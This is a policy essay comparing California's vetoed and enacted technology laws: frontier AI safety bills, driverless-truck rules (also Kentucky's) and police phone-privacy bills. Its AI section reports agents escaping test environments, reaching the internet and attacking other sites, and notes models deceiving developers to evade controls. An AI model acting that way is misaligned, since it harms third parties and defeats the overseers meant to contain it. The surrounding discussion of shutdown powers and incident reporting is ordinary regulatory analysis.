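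SB 53 kept the size-based trigger that Newsom had criticized, with the same number of operations. The second test changed from the model's cost to the company's revenue, which is less closely related to the "actual risks" Newsom wanted to regulate. Like SB 1047, SB 53 would probably miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, and its coverage doesn't depend on whether anyone uses a model in a "high-risk" setting.

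Newsom could reasonably have accepted a crude threshold in SB 53 because the law mostly requires companies to publish information, so a company covered by mistake loses little. But that would mean the problem with SB 1047 was how much it required, rather than where it set its threshold. And if SB 1047 risked giving the public a false sense of security, SB 53 risked it more, because it uses much the same threshold and requires less.

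Developers no longer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or be able to shut a model down. Computing providers no longer had to identify their customers. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the Legislature on fiscal matters, described the remaining requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of capabilities, uses, risks and incidents. It was reviewing a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

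SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists duties to write, publish and "comply with" a framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, even if no one has been harmed. SB 1047's penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest covered model trained from scratch.

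$1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets SB 53's revenue test. The company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

### Outside verifiers and auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that covered some of what SB 53 had left out. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes these as having enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

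An auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety framework even if the framework is poor, while a verifier is supposed to judge whether the model is safe.

Both laws address a practical obstacle to mandatory checks, the lack of an official way to tell whether an AI auditor was competent and independent of the company. But they mainly create a supply of qualified auditors. Later that month Newsom asked his agencies how the state could require frontier developers to use them, which suggests that the laws had not settled that question.

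### The reversal in September 2026

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger rules by November 16. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that some of the ideas came from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years before, including a "kill switch" for shutting off AI systems in an emergency. Newsom also wanted advice on placing outside safety evaluators inside AI companies, independently verifying the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents.

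The order by itself required none of this. It only asked experts to consider a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

Kuang attributes the change of course to several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other companies and websites. Newsom's order also cites apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons, and agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols.

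A researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month had warned that the technology could "kill all humans". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in development, and several other industry leaders had endorsed the idea. President Trump called such appeals a "conspiracy".

The incidents exposed a gap in SB 53. The law counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which hacking a website normally does not. The developer might still have to report a hack under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have disputed whether a given hack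 met that test too, but it did not require injury. Newsom's order asked for reporting rules that would reach "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

Congress had still not enacted a frontier AI law when Newsom issued the order. In 2024 much of the industry had urged him to veto SB 1047, but in 2026 some of its leaders were asking for restraint and the public was alarmed. Either a sincere change of mind after the incidents or plans to run for president would explain the order.

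### What the November report recommends

The state's Government Operations Agency released the 85-page report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18, 2026, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Reich had been a senior advisor to the federal AI Safety Institute.

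The main recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

- The state, and not the companies, would set baseline safety standards, which all AI companies would have to follow.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification while training, developing and deploying their models.
- They would report more kinds of safety incidents and develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
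- The state would have the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

State standards would reverse a basic choice in SB 53, which lets each large developer write its own framework. If Anthropic's 2024 objection still holds and nobody knows which precautions work, a state standard could lock in a bad precaution as easily as a good one. But a company that writes its own rules has an obvious reason to make them easy to meet, and competition adds another. Independent testing would help with both problems, because testers can find out whether a precaution works, whoever chose it.

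Applying the standards to all AI companies would answer Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too. It would also cover the small firms that Pelosi had praised the veto for protecting. Much would therefore depend on how much the baseline requires of a company whose models can do little harm.

A shutdown order works only if someone can reach the computers running the AI. The company can switch off its own servers, but the state would have trouble stopping a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. Wider incident reporting matters because someone has to notice an emergency before a shutdown can be ordered.

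The newest idea is a cap on AI-driven development, which the agency proposed only as a power the state could use once such work created a material risk of catastrophe. *Newsom*, a campaign page from AI Special Session, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap now because they think the technology moves faster than government and the danger may become clear too late.

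This is a serious problem for any standby power, especially one aimed at a process that speeds itself up. An immediate cap is also difficult, because it requires deciding how much help engineers may take from AI before the model counts as designing its successor. Faster reporting from inside the companies would make a standby power more credible.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects praise for the report from several AI policy groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "excellent, super useful and sharp". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, urged Newsom and the Legislature to put its recommendations into law. The article relies on material from the governor's office, which had little reason to circulate criticism.

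### The three versions compared

The last column covers only the proposals that the governor's office listed in November 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Baseline standards for all AI companies |
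| Safety plan | Developer writes, follows and publishes a protocol; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Large developer writes, follows and publishes a framework; no ban on release | State sets the baseline standards |
| Audits | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | None required | Independent testing and verification at all stages |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement | Companies need verified shutdown plans; state can order a shutdown |
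| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | More kinds of incident |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general can seek damages | No duty of care and no new claim for damages | Not listed |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then up to 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Not listed |
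| Regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, alongside a state agency | No new body; emergency office receives reports and attorney general enforces | State can set standards, order shutdowns and cap AI-driven development |

The 2026 proposals go further than SB 1047 on standards and emergency powers, but not on liability, relying on inspection instead. Liability was central to the 2024 dispute because a developer that had to pay for a disaster would have a reason to prevent even one that inspectors had not anticipated.

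### No special session yet, and a new governor

As of December 5, 2026, the recommendations are not law, and Newsom has not called a special session to consider them. A California governor can summon the Legislature outside its regular calendar to take up subjects the governor names, but can't make it pass anything. A special session could put the recommendations into effect sooner, since a law passed in a regular session normally doesn't take effect until the following January.

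Newsom raised the possibility of a special session on AI safety in September. On November 23 he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety as Time in Office* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly committed to a session.

On December 1 Newsom said his successor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely to call the session. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that a new Legislature takes office on December 7, leaving Newsom only a few weeks to work with it before his term ends in January 2027. He said four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development, and McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

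Newsom also plans to issue another executive order the week of December 7 so that agencies can start preparing to carry out these bills before they pass. The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026) notes that the order would create no new law. Under such an order, an agency can draft forms and hire staff, but it can't make a company accept an outside evaluator, and the next governor can withdraw the order.

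The decision now passes to Becerra, a former state attorney general. He has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". That list covers most of the report but omits the cap on AI-driven development. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on", which leaves him free to add to it or cut from it. Because he did not veto SB 1047 himself, he may find it easier to sign a similar bill.

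### A better-informed law, or two lost years

One reading is that the veto led to a better-informed law in California. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because making rules too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way out, because companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies can check their claims, and what the state learns can inform the next law. They add that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

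These writers are not neutral. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, and Cuéllar, who helped lead that group, also contributed to *Trust but Verify* and now works at Anthropic. Their admissions therefore carry more weight than their praise. They say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. The first two were also among SB 1047's aims.

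SB 53 was easier to pass than SB 1047 and easier for companies to accept. An earlier version had cleared the Assembly privacy committee 10 to 0, and Anthropic, which had written only a hesitant letter about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Nobody knows whether companies would have fought SB 1047 in court, and Anthropic had told Newsom that compliance was feasible. If they would have fought it for years, a more modest law that they obey may achieve more.

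The other reading is that the veto deprived California of two years of stronger duties. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and shutdown capability from January 2025 and outside audits from 2026. Instead, California had no frontier safety law in 2025 and a disclosure law in 2026, and it cannot impose the stronger duties before 2027. Even CalCompute, which few people opposed, was delayed by a year. The California Legislature's digest of SB 1047 gives January 1, 2026, as the deadline for the cluster's framework, while the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* now gives January 1, 2027.

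One way to choose between the readings is to ask which of the 2026 proposals depended on something California did not know in 2024. The cap on AI-driven development arguably did, as did the wider definition of an incident, because the escapes showed which events SB 53 did not cover. A system for certifying verifiers also emerged during those two years. But the bill Newsom vetoed already included audits and shutdown capability, and the working group had recommended outside evaluation three months before he signed SB 53 without it. For those duties, the delay provided little new information, so the second reading is the better one.

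SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the escapes. Its ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied, because the agents were still in testing. An auditor checking whether a company had followed its protocol might have found nothing wrong if the protocol barely covered test environments. The incident rule would have made a more definite difference, because it would have required a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if its agent had escaped in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

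## Driverless trucks in California and Kentucky

A year before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in every heavy self-driving truck. His main reason, which he did not give for vetoing SB 1047, was that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the authority it needed. He vetoed nearly the same bill in 2024. The DMV finished its rules in April 2026, and they let companies work toward running trucks with nobody on board.

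### What the two bills required

Assembly Bill 316 (California Legislature, 2023), by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, covered autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, from large delivery vans to tractor-trailers. It would have required a trained "human safety operator" inside whenever they used public roads, even for testing. The DMV would have had to report on the technology's safety and its effect on jobs by 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later.

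The Teamsters union sponsored the bill and highway safety advocates backed it. Driverless technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and chambers of commerce opposed it. The Assembly passed it by 69 to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Both votes exceeded the number needed to override a veto. Some Republicans voted for the bill. Senator Brian Jones of San Diego said that self-driving technology was "simply not there yet" for heavy trucks, according to Trucking Dive.

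Aguiar-Curry's second bill, AB 2286, was more specific about how the human requirement could end. Under the April 2024 version, the DMV would first report to the Legislature, which would then hold a hearing (California Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2024). The DMV could not issue a permit for driverless commercial use until a year after the hearing, and then only if the Legislature and the governor expressly authorized it. Companies would also have to report collisions and "disengagements", times when the self-driving system fails or a person has to take over. The Teamsters (2024) reported a final vote of 31 to 3 in the Assembly, but the total fits the 40-seat Senate.

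California had no driverless trucks on its roads for either bill to remove. DMV regulations banned all autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds, even with a driver on board, because heavier vehicles do more damage in a crash. But in January 2023 the DMV held a workshop on lifting the ban. The bills were meant to settle whether the DMV or the Legislature would decide when trucks could run without a human in the cab.

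### The first veto: the DMV already had the power

In his veto message of September 22, 2023, Newsom (2023) called AB 316 "unnecessary". He wrote that the Legislature had given the DMV authority over autonomous vehicles in 2012, and that the DMV consulted the highway patrol and federal regulators, monitored the vehicles and could suspend permits.

He was right about the law, because the 2012 statute lets the DMV add whatever requirements it considers necessary for driverless vehicles. It could have required a human operator without a new bill. The industry added that the DMV had years of experience with self-driving cars. An agency can also change a rule more easily than the Legislature can change a statute, which matters when the technology is improving quickly.

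The bill's supporters doubted that the DMV would use the power it had. "The DMV has not done a great job of regulating this space," said Laura Friedman, who chaired the Assembly's transportation committee, in the *Los Angeles Times* article "Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV." Newsom had said in May that he had "great confidence" in the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, a Silicon Valley businessman he had appointed.

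The best evidence in this dispute is how the DMV had handled robotaxis. A company could get a permit for commercial service by certifying that its cars could obey traffic law. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that cars then stopped for hours until someone removed them, one hit a cyclist, and another hit a fire truck. The DMV often let companies expand their hours within weeks of such incidents. It also knew little about these incidents, because companies with commercial permits did not have to report disengagements. San Francisco officials learned of many stalled cars only from 911 calls.

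Soon after the first veto, a Cruise robotaxi drove over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit, showing that it had real authority, but it took more than 20 days and acted only after discovering that Cruise had not at first shown it the full video of the incident. The episode supports the legislators' position more than Newsom's, although robotaxis on city streets are only partly comparable to trucks on freeways.

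The two sides also disagreed about safety. The industry argued that autonomous vehicles don't drive drunk, text or fall asleep. The committee's figures suggest that these advantages are smaller for trucks than for cars. In fatal crashes in 2020, investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32% of the truck drivers and 55% of the car drivers. In 63% of the large trucks' fatal crashes, the critical event was something else in the truck's lane or moving into it. A computer might brake faster than a person in those cases, but automatic emergency braking can provide much of that benefit with the driver still in the cab.

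### The second veto: California as the exception

Newsom vetoed AB 2286 on September 27, 2024, writing that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state to "actively prohibit" them (Newsom, 2024). This version of the argument about harm to innovation was an odd one to use against AB 2286, because the DMV had imposed the prohibition and the bill would not have stopped the DMV from lifting it for trucks with a human on board.

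He also cited draft rules, published by the DMV in August, that would have confined heavy autonomous vehicles largely to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this would allow freight runs between hubs near highways. The draft excluded passengers, hazardous materials, household moves and oversize loads. In 2023 Newsom had expected a draft "in the coming months", and the DMV published it eleven months later. His second veto was still better supported than his first, because legislators could now see how the DMV meant to use its authority.

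Newsom's other new complaint was that the bill's backers had refused "multiple rounds of suggested amendments" from his office. He didn't describe the amendments, so outsiders can't judge from his message which side was being unreasonable. After the first veto, legislators almost certainly knew his position on a "nearly identical" bill. They may have believed that a second large majority would change his mind, or wanted to show the Teamsters that they were still trying.

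In 2024, Newsom also vetoed AB 3061, which would have eased the shortage of data. Starting July 31, 2025, the bill would have required makers of autonomous vehicles of any size to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement to the DMV, along with any assault or harassment of a passenger or safety driver. The DMV adopted its own wider reporting rules nine months after that date.

### What the DMV's rules require

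Progress after the second veto was slow. In April 2025 the DMV had still not begun formal rulemaking for heavy vehicles, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025). The final rules were approved on April 28, 2026, 31 months after Newsom first offered them as the alternative to a law.

The rules removed the ban on heavy freight vehicles. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts the minimum for heavy vehicles at 500,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, ten times the minimum for light ones. Only 200,000 of the combined million miles must be driven in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026),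 an analysis by a law firm that advises the industry.

A million miles of driving is weak evidence about fatal crashes. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a system causes deaths at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it causes none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). For a system ten times as deadly as the average, *r* is 1 in 10 million, so *rn* is 0.1 over a million miles and the system has about a 90% chance of completing the test without a death. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is no deadlier than average would take about 300 million miles without a death.

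The mileage requirement can reveal common faults, but assessing the risk of rare disasters depends much more on the "safety case" that each company must now submit. This is a structured argument, with evidence on at least 14 topics, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV previously relied on companies' own certification, but it will now evaluate the safety case, with outside experts if it chooses. It must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury before allowing commercial use. Covington points out that the rules do not define the term, so the decision still depends on the DMV's judgment.

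Several other provisions respond to the trouble with robotaxis:

- Since July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an autonomous vehicle commit an apparent traffic violation, and the company has 72 hours to respond.
- Companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, and must direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order.
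- They must report system failures, hard braking, miles traveled and vehicles that become stuck.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which it operates, without having to suspend its permit altogether.

A DMV that uses these tools will be a stronger regulator than the one legislators complained about in 2023. Partial restrictions are especially useful, since an agency may hesitate to shut down a whole company over a few stalled cars.

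### The promised process on jobs

Newsom made a second definite promise in his first message, directing the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency to lead a "stakeholder process" in 2024 that would recommend ways to reduce the effect of driverless trucks on employment.

The agency does not appear to have published any recommendations, and there is no clear sign that any meetings took place. When Newsom vetoed AB 2286 in September 2024, the year the work was due, he wrote about protecting workers but did not mention the labor process. A legislative analysis in April 2025 discussed the DMV's draft rules in detail but did not mention the process either. Unless the agency did the work without publicizing it, the promise was not kept.

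Researchers at the University of California did some of the work the agency might have done. *Autonomous Trucking*, from the UC Davis MoSAIC Initiative, draws on interviews with 18 experts from industry, labor and government, and considers three possible paths: gradual automation, a mixture of human and autonomous driving, and full autonomy. But the paper doesn't commit the state to anything, and it didn't involve unions and companies negotiating with each other.

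An official study would have been useful because the estimates of job losses vary so much. Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023) reports an estimate of a quarter of a million from Lorena Gonzalez of the California Labor Federation. Two years later, her federation counted just over half a million Californians who drive for a living, including bus and taxi drivers. Aguiar-Curry said up to 3 million transportation-related jobs were at risk, which must include many people who don't drive. None of these figures comes with a date for the losses, and the timing matters a great deal for retraining.

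### The first trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit

In August 2026, the California DMV issued its first permits for testing heavy self-driving trucks. The developers Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive them, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). On September 22, Kodiak began hauling produce about 225 miles from Fresno to Los Angeles with the trucking company DTL Transport. *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reports that a safety driver sits behind the wheel and that Kodiak would need separate permits to operate without one.

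So far, California's trucks operate much as AB 316 would have required, but that could change within a few years. Five trucks making one round trip a day on Kodiak's route would cover the 200,000 California miles in about three months, and companies can drive the other 800,000 elsewhere. Reviews of permits and safety cases will add time. Under the April 2024 version of AB 2286, the DMV's report would not have been due until 2031 if testing had begun on the same date. If the DMV had taken until then, the human would have stayed in the cab until at least 2032.

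The Teamsters sued on August 5, 2026, before Kodiak received its permit. Teamsters California (2026) accused the DMV of circumventing the law in making the rules. In the suit, which names several state agencies and their leaders, the union calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The union asked the court to declare that the state had adopted the rules in error and to stop the DMV from enforcing them. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and testing had gone ahead.

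The suit is mainly about how the DMV adopted the rules, so if the plaintiffs win, the DMV might only have to redo the rulemaking. But if a court struck down the rules and restored the old ones, heavy autonomous vehicles would be illegal even with a driver, which is stricter than what either vetoed bill would have required. Becerra, the incoming governor, would then have to decide whether the state should appeal or write new rules.

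### Whether the rules replace the bills

Newsom promised rules on heavy autonomous vehicles, made in a public process. Unless a court decides otherwise, the DMV fulfilled that promise by adopting them. Most of the rules' safety provisions are also more detailed than anything in AB 316 or AB 2286, neither of which required a safety case or a quick response to emergency crews.

The bills' central requirement was a human in the cab until the Legislature had seen years of evidence, and AB 2286 would also have given the Legislature a vote. The rules, however, require a human only for the first 500,000 miles and leave everything after that to the DMV. They are a partial substitute for people who supported the bills because driverless trucks might crash, but they offer nothing to those who wanted to protect jobs or distrusted the DMV.

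The vetoes had this effect because existing law already let the governor's administration act alone. The status quo was a complete ban on driverless trucks, which was stricter than the bills, and the DMV, an agency under the governor, could lift it whenever it finished its rules. The Legislature could prevent that only with the governor's signature or a veto override, which it did not attempt. When a governor says existing authority is enough, the agency's plans for that authority therefore matter. In 2023, the DMV was considering allowing driverless trucks on the roads.

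Legislators have tried twice more to regulate the vehicles. In 2025, Aguiar-Curry's AB 33 would have banned driverless vehicles of any size from delivering goods directly to homes and businesses, while allowing driverless trucks to run between freight hubs. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7 (Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, *California Assembly Passes AB 33 with Bipartisan Support*, 2025), but it was moved to the Senate's inactive file that September (LegiScan, *CA AB33*, 2025).

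Newsom did sign Senate Bill 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese, on September 30, 2026. The bill, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a license valid in California. Companies must send technicians to crashes immediately and give the DMV data on incidents every quarter. The law takes effect in July 2028. It addresses the vetoed bills' concern with human oversight, but the humans are in a remote office or a repair vehicle rather than in the truck. That may be enough to move a stalled truck, but it will help less if the truck catches fire, since human truck drivers carry extinguishers and a technician may be many miles away.

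### Kentucky, where the governor wanted the driver

Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, vetoed House Bill 135 on safety grounds on April 10, 2023. The bill would have let companies run driverless vehicles with no human on board. The Senate passed it 21 to 16 and the House gave final approval 59 to 40, both on March 30, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 135* (2023).

In his veto message, Beshear called the bill "ambiguous" and criticized a last-minute switch of Senate committees (Bittenbender, 2023, *Kentucky autonomous vehicle bill vetoed by Beshear*). He wrote that other states had first required extensive testing with a licensed human behind the wheel. Legislators could not override the veto because they had passed the bill on the last day of their session.

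They returned in 2024 with House Bill 7. Its one concession was to require a human driver in vehicles over 62,000 pounds until July 31, 2026. The bill also limited the power of local governments to make their own rules. The House voted down an amendment that would have extended the two-year requirement to all commercial vehicles. The Senate rejected one that would have raised the minimum insurance from $1 million to $5 million, the amount in the 2023 bill.

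Beshear vetoed House Bill 7 on April 5, 2024, writing that it "does not fully address questions about the safety and security" of the vehicles, according to WDRB (2024). He again asked for a long period of testing with a human driver. The bill's two-year rule only partly met this objection. It left out lighter vehicles and required no testing, so it would expire on a set date even if no autonomous truck had driven in Kentucky. California's later requirement of 500,000 miles with a safety driver is closer to what Beshear wanted.

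Organized labor, an ally of Beshear, opposed both Kentucky bills, so his motives may have been as mixed as Newsom's. Both governors are Democrats, and both heard the same warnings from the Teamsters about safety and jobs. Newsom trusted his agency to decide when trucks could run without a driver, whereas Beshear wanted the testing done first.

*House Bill 7* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2024) records that the legislature overrode Beshear on April 12, by 58 to 40 in the House and 21 to 15 in the Senate. The bill had first passed the Senate by 20 to 18, just enough for an override under Kentucky's majority rule. Under California's rule, the override would have needed 26 Senate votes and failed. California's AB 316 passed that state's Senate with 36 of 40 votes but never became law. Kentucky's requirement for a human driver in the heaviest trucks expired on July 31, 2026, thirteen days before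 California gave Kodiak permission to test with a human driver.

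## Police use of phone records, facial recognition and plate readers

Between 2011 and 2013, Newsom's predecessor, Jerry Brown, vetoed three bills that would have made California police get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, tracking a phone's location or reading stored messages. Brown wanted the courts to decide when police could search a phone, much as Newsom wanted a state agency to decide when trucks could run without drivers. In 2015 Brown signed a fourth bill that covered all three practices. The risk in these cases came from the government's own use of technology, so the main opponents were police and prosecutors, and several large technology companies supported regulation.

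### Phone searches and the courts

When police arrest someone, they can search what the person is carrying without a warrant, mainly to find weapons and stop the suspect from destroying evidence. In early 2011 the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Diaz* that this power extends to the contents of a phone.

State Senator Mark Leno of San Francisco responded with Senate Bill 914. The final text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB914* (2011), would have required officers to get a judge's warrant to search the information in a portable electronic device after an arrest, unless another established exception applied. The bill's findings addressed both reasons for the ordinary arrest rule. A phone in police custody does not usually threaten an officer, and police can preserve its data while they wait for a judge. Supporters quoted by the California Assembly (2011) added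 that Ohio's supreme court already required warrants and that federal agents also got them.

The bill passed the Assembly by 70 to 0 and the Senate by 32 to 4, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Brown (2011) vetoed it on October 9, arguing in two sentences that it would overturn the *Diaz* decision and that courts were "better suited to resolve the complex and case-specific issues" in search law.

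The first sentence doesn't identify a flaw, because *Diaz* decided what the Constitution allows police to do, and a legislature can allow them less. The second is a serious argument, because a judge can adjust a rule to the facts of each search, while a statute applies to situations its drafters never imagined. But Orin Kerr, a law professor at George Washington University, took the opposite view in Reason's *Phone Frisking* (2011), saying that courts find it very difficult to decide search cases about developing technology. Courts also have to wait for a suitable case, and the courts Brown was leaving the question to had just answered it or refused to take it up. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Governor Brown Vetoes Bill on Searching Cell Phones Incident to Arrest* (2011) pointed out that the US Supreme Court had declined to hear *Diaz* only a week before the veto.

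Both votes were large enough for an override, but the Senate dropped the matter in March 2012 without holding one.

### Location data and stored messages

Leno's next bill, SB 1434, would have required a warrant to obtain the location of an electronic device. The ACLU of Northern California's *California Location Privacy Act of 2012* explains that each warrant could have covered no more than 30 days. The Assembly passed the bill 63 to 11 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to the California Legislature.

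Brown vetoed the bill on September 30, 2012. He conceded that "legislative action" might be needed to keep the law current, a change from his message the year before. But he was not convinced that the bill struck the right balance between privacy and "the operational needs of law enforcement". He did not say whether he objected to the warrant requirement, the 30-day limit or something else, so Leno had little guidance for drafting another version.

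Brown did sign a competing bill, AB 2055, sponsored by the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office. Earlier that year, the US Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Jones* that police need a warrant to attach a GPS tracker to a car and monitor it for a month. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had sponsored SB 1434, complained that AB 2055 merely said police *could* apply for such a warrant. EFF had an interest in criticizing the rival bill, but AB 2055 was indeed narrow, covering only GPS trackers. Police can also learn where a phone has been from the phone company, without installing anything, and *Jones* did not decide whether they need a warrant to do so.

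The third bill, SB 467, covered the contents of emails and other messages held by service providers. A 1986 federal law let police obtain some of these, mainly older ones, with a subpoena or court order instead of a warrant. SB 467 would have required a warrant every time. It passed the Assembly 73 to 3 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

Brown (2013) objected to new notice requirements that he said "could impede ongoing criminal investigations". Police would have had three days after getting the messages to give the person under investigation a copy of the warrant and describe the inquiry, according to *California Governor Vetoes Electronic Communications Privacy Bill*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. Brown did not object to the warrant requirement itself, saying police already obtained warrants "in the vast majority of cases".

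This was the most specific of Brown's three objections. Suspects who learn of an investigation can delete files or warn their associates. As EFF pointed out, however, the bill would have let the government delay notice for 90 days if telling the suspect would impede the investigation, and renew the delay for as long as necessary. The remaining burden was requesting delays and keeping track of when they ran out.

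Brown's claim about the "vast majority of cases" is harder to check. Leno's office later reported that only about a quarter of American police requests to Google in the first half of 2014 were warrants. That figure is national, and it combines requests for messages with requests for less private records, such as a customer's name. California's district attorneys said that prosecutors in the state could not get any electronic evidence without a judge's review.

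### *Riley v. California*

In June 2014 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the rule in *Diaz*, holding in *Riley v. California* that police need a warrant to search the digital information on a phone they seize during an arrest. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2015), the Court reasoned that searching a purse may protect an officer or save evidence, but there is less need to search a phone immediately, and doing so intrudes far more on privacy because a phone holds so much information of so many kinds.

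The Legislature had made much the same points in SB 914. *Riley* gave Californians the bill's protection about two and a half years after the bill would have taken effect. Brown could fairly say that the courts had reached a good answer, but everyone whose phone police searched in the meantime had lacked that protection. *Riley* also did not decide whether police need a warrant for location records or messages held by companies.

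Justice Samuel Alito also disagreed with Brown about who should make these rules. He supported the result in *Riley* but wrote separately that it would be "very unfortunate" to leave privacy mainly to federal courts and "the blunt instrument of the Fourth Amendment", the constitutional rule on searches. The New Republic quotes his view that elected legislatures are better placed to respond to new technology. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, he offered to reconsider the ruling if lawmakers drew reasonable distinctions between kinds of information.

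### The bill Brown signed

In 2015 Leno tried again with SB 178, the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), written with Joel Anderson, a Republican senator. It generally requires a warrant for information on a device, messages held by a provider, location data and metadata (such as who contacted whom and when). It also covers StingRays, devices that police use to collect information from phones remotely. Police can act without a warrant in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but must seek a judge's approval within three days. Brown signed it on October 8, 2015.

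| Bill | Warrant required for | Assembly vote | Senate vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 914 (2011) | Searching a phone after an arrest | 70–0 | 32–4 | Vetoed; courts better suited |
| SB 1434 (2012) | A device's location | 63–11 | 33–3 | Vetoed; wrong balance |
| SB 467 (2013) | Contents of stored messages | 73–3 | 34–1 | Vetoed; notice could impede investigations |
| SB 178 (2015) | All of the above, and metadata | 57–13 | 34–4 | Signed |

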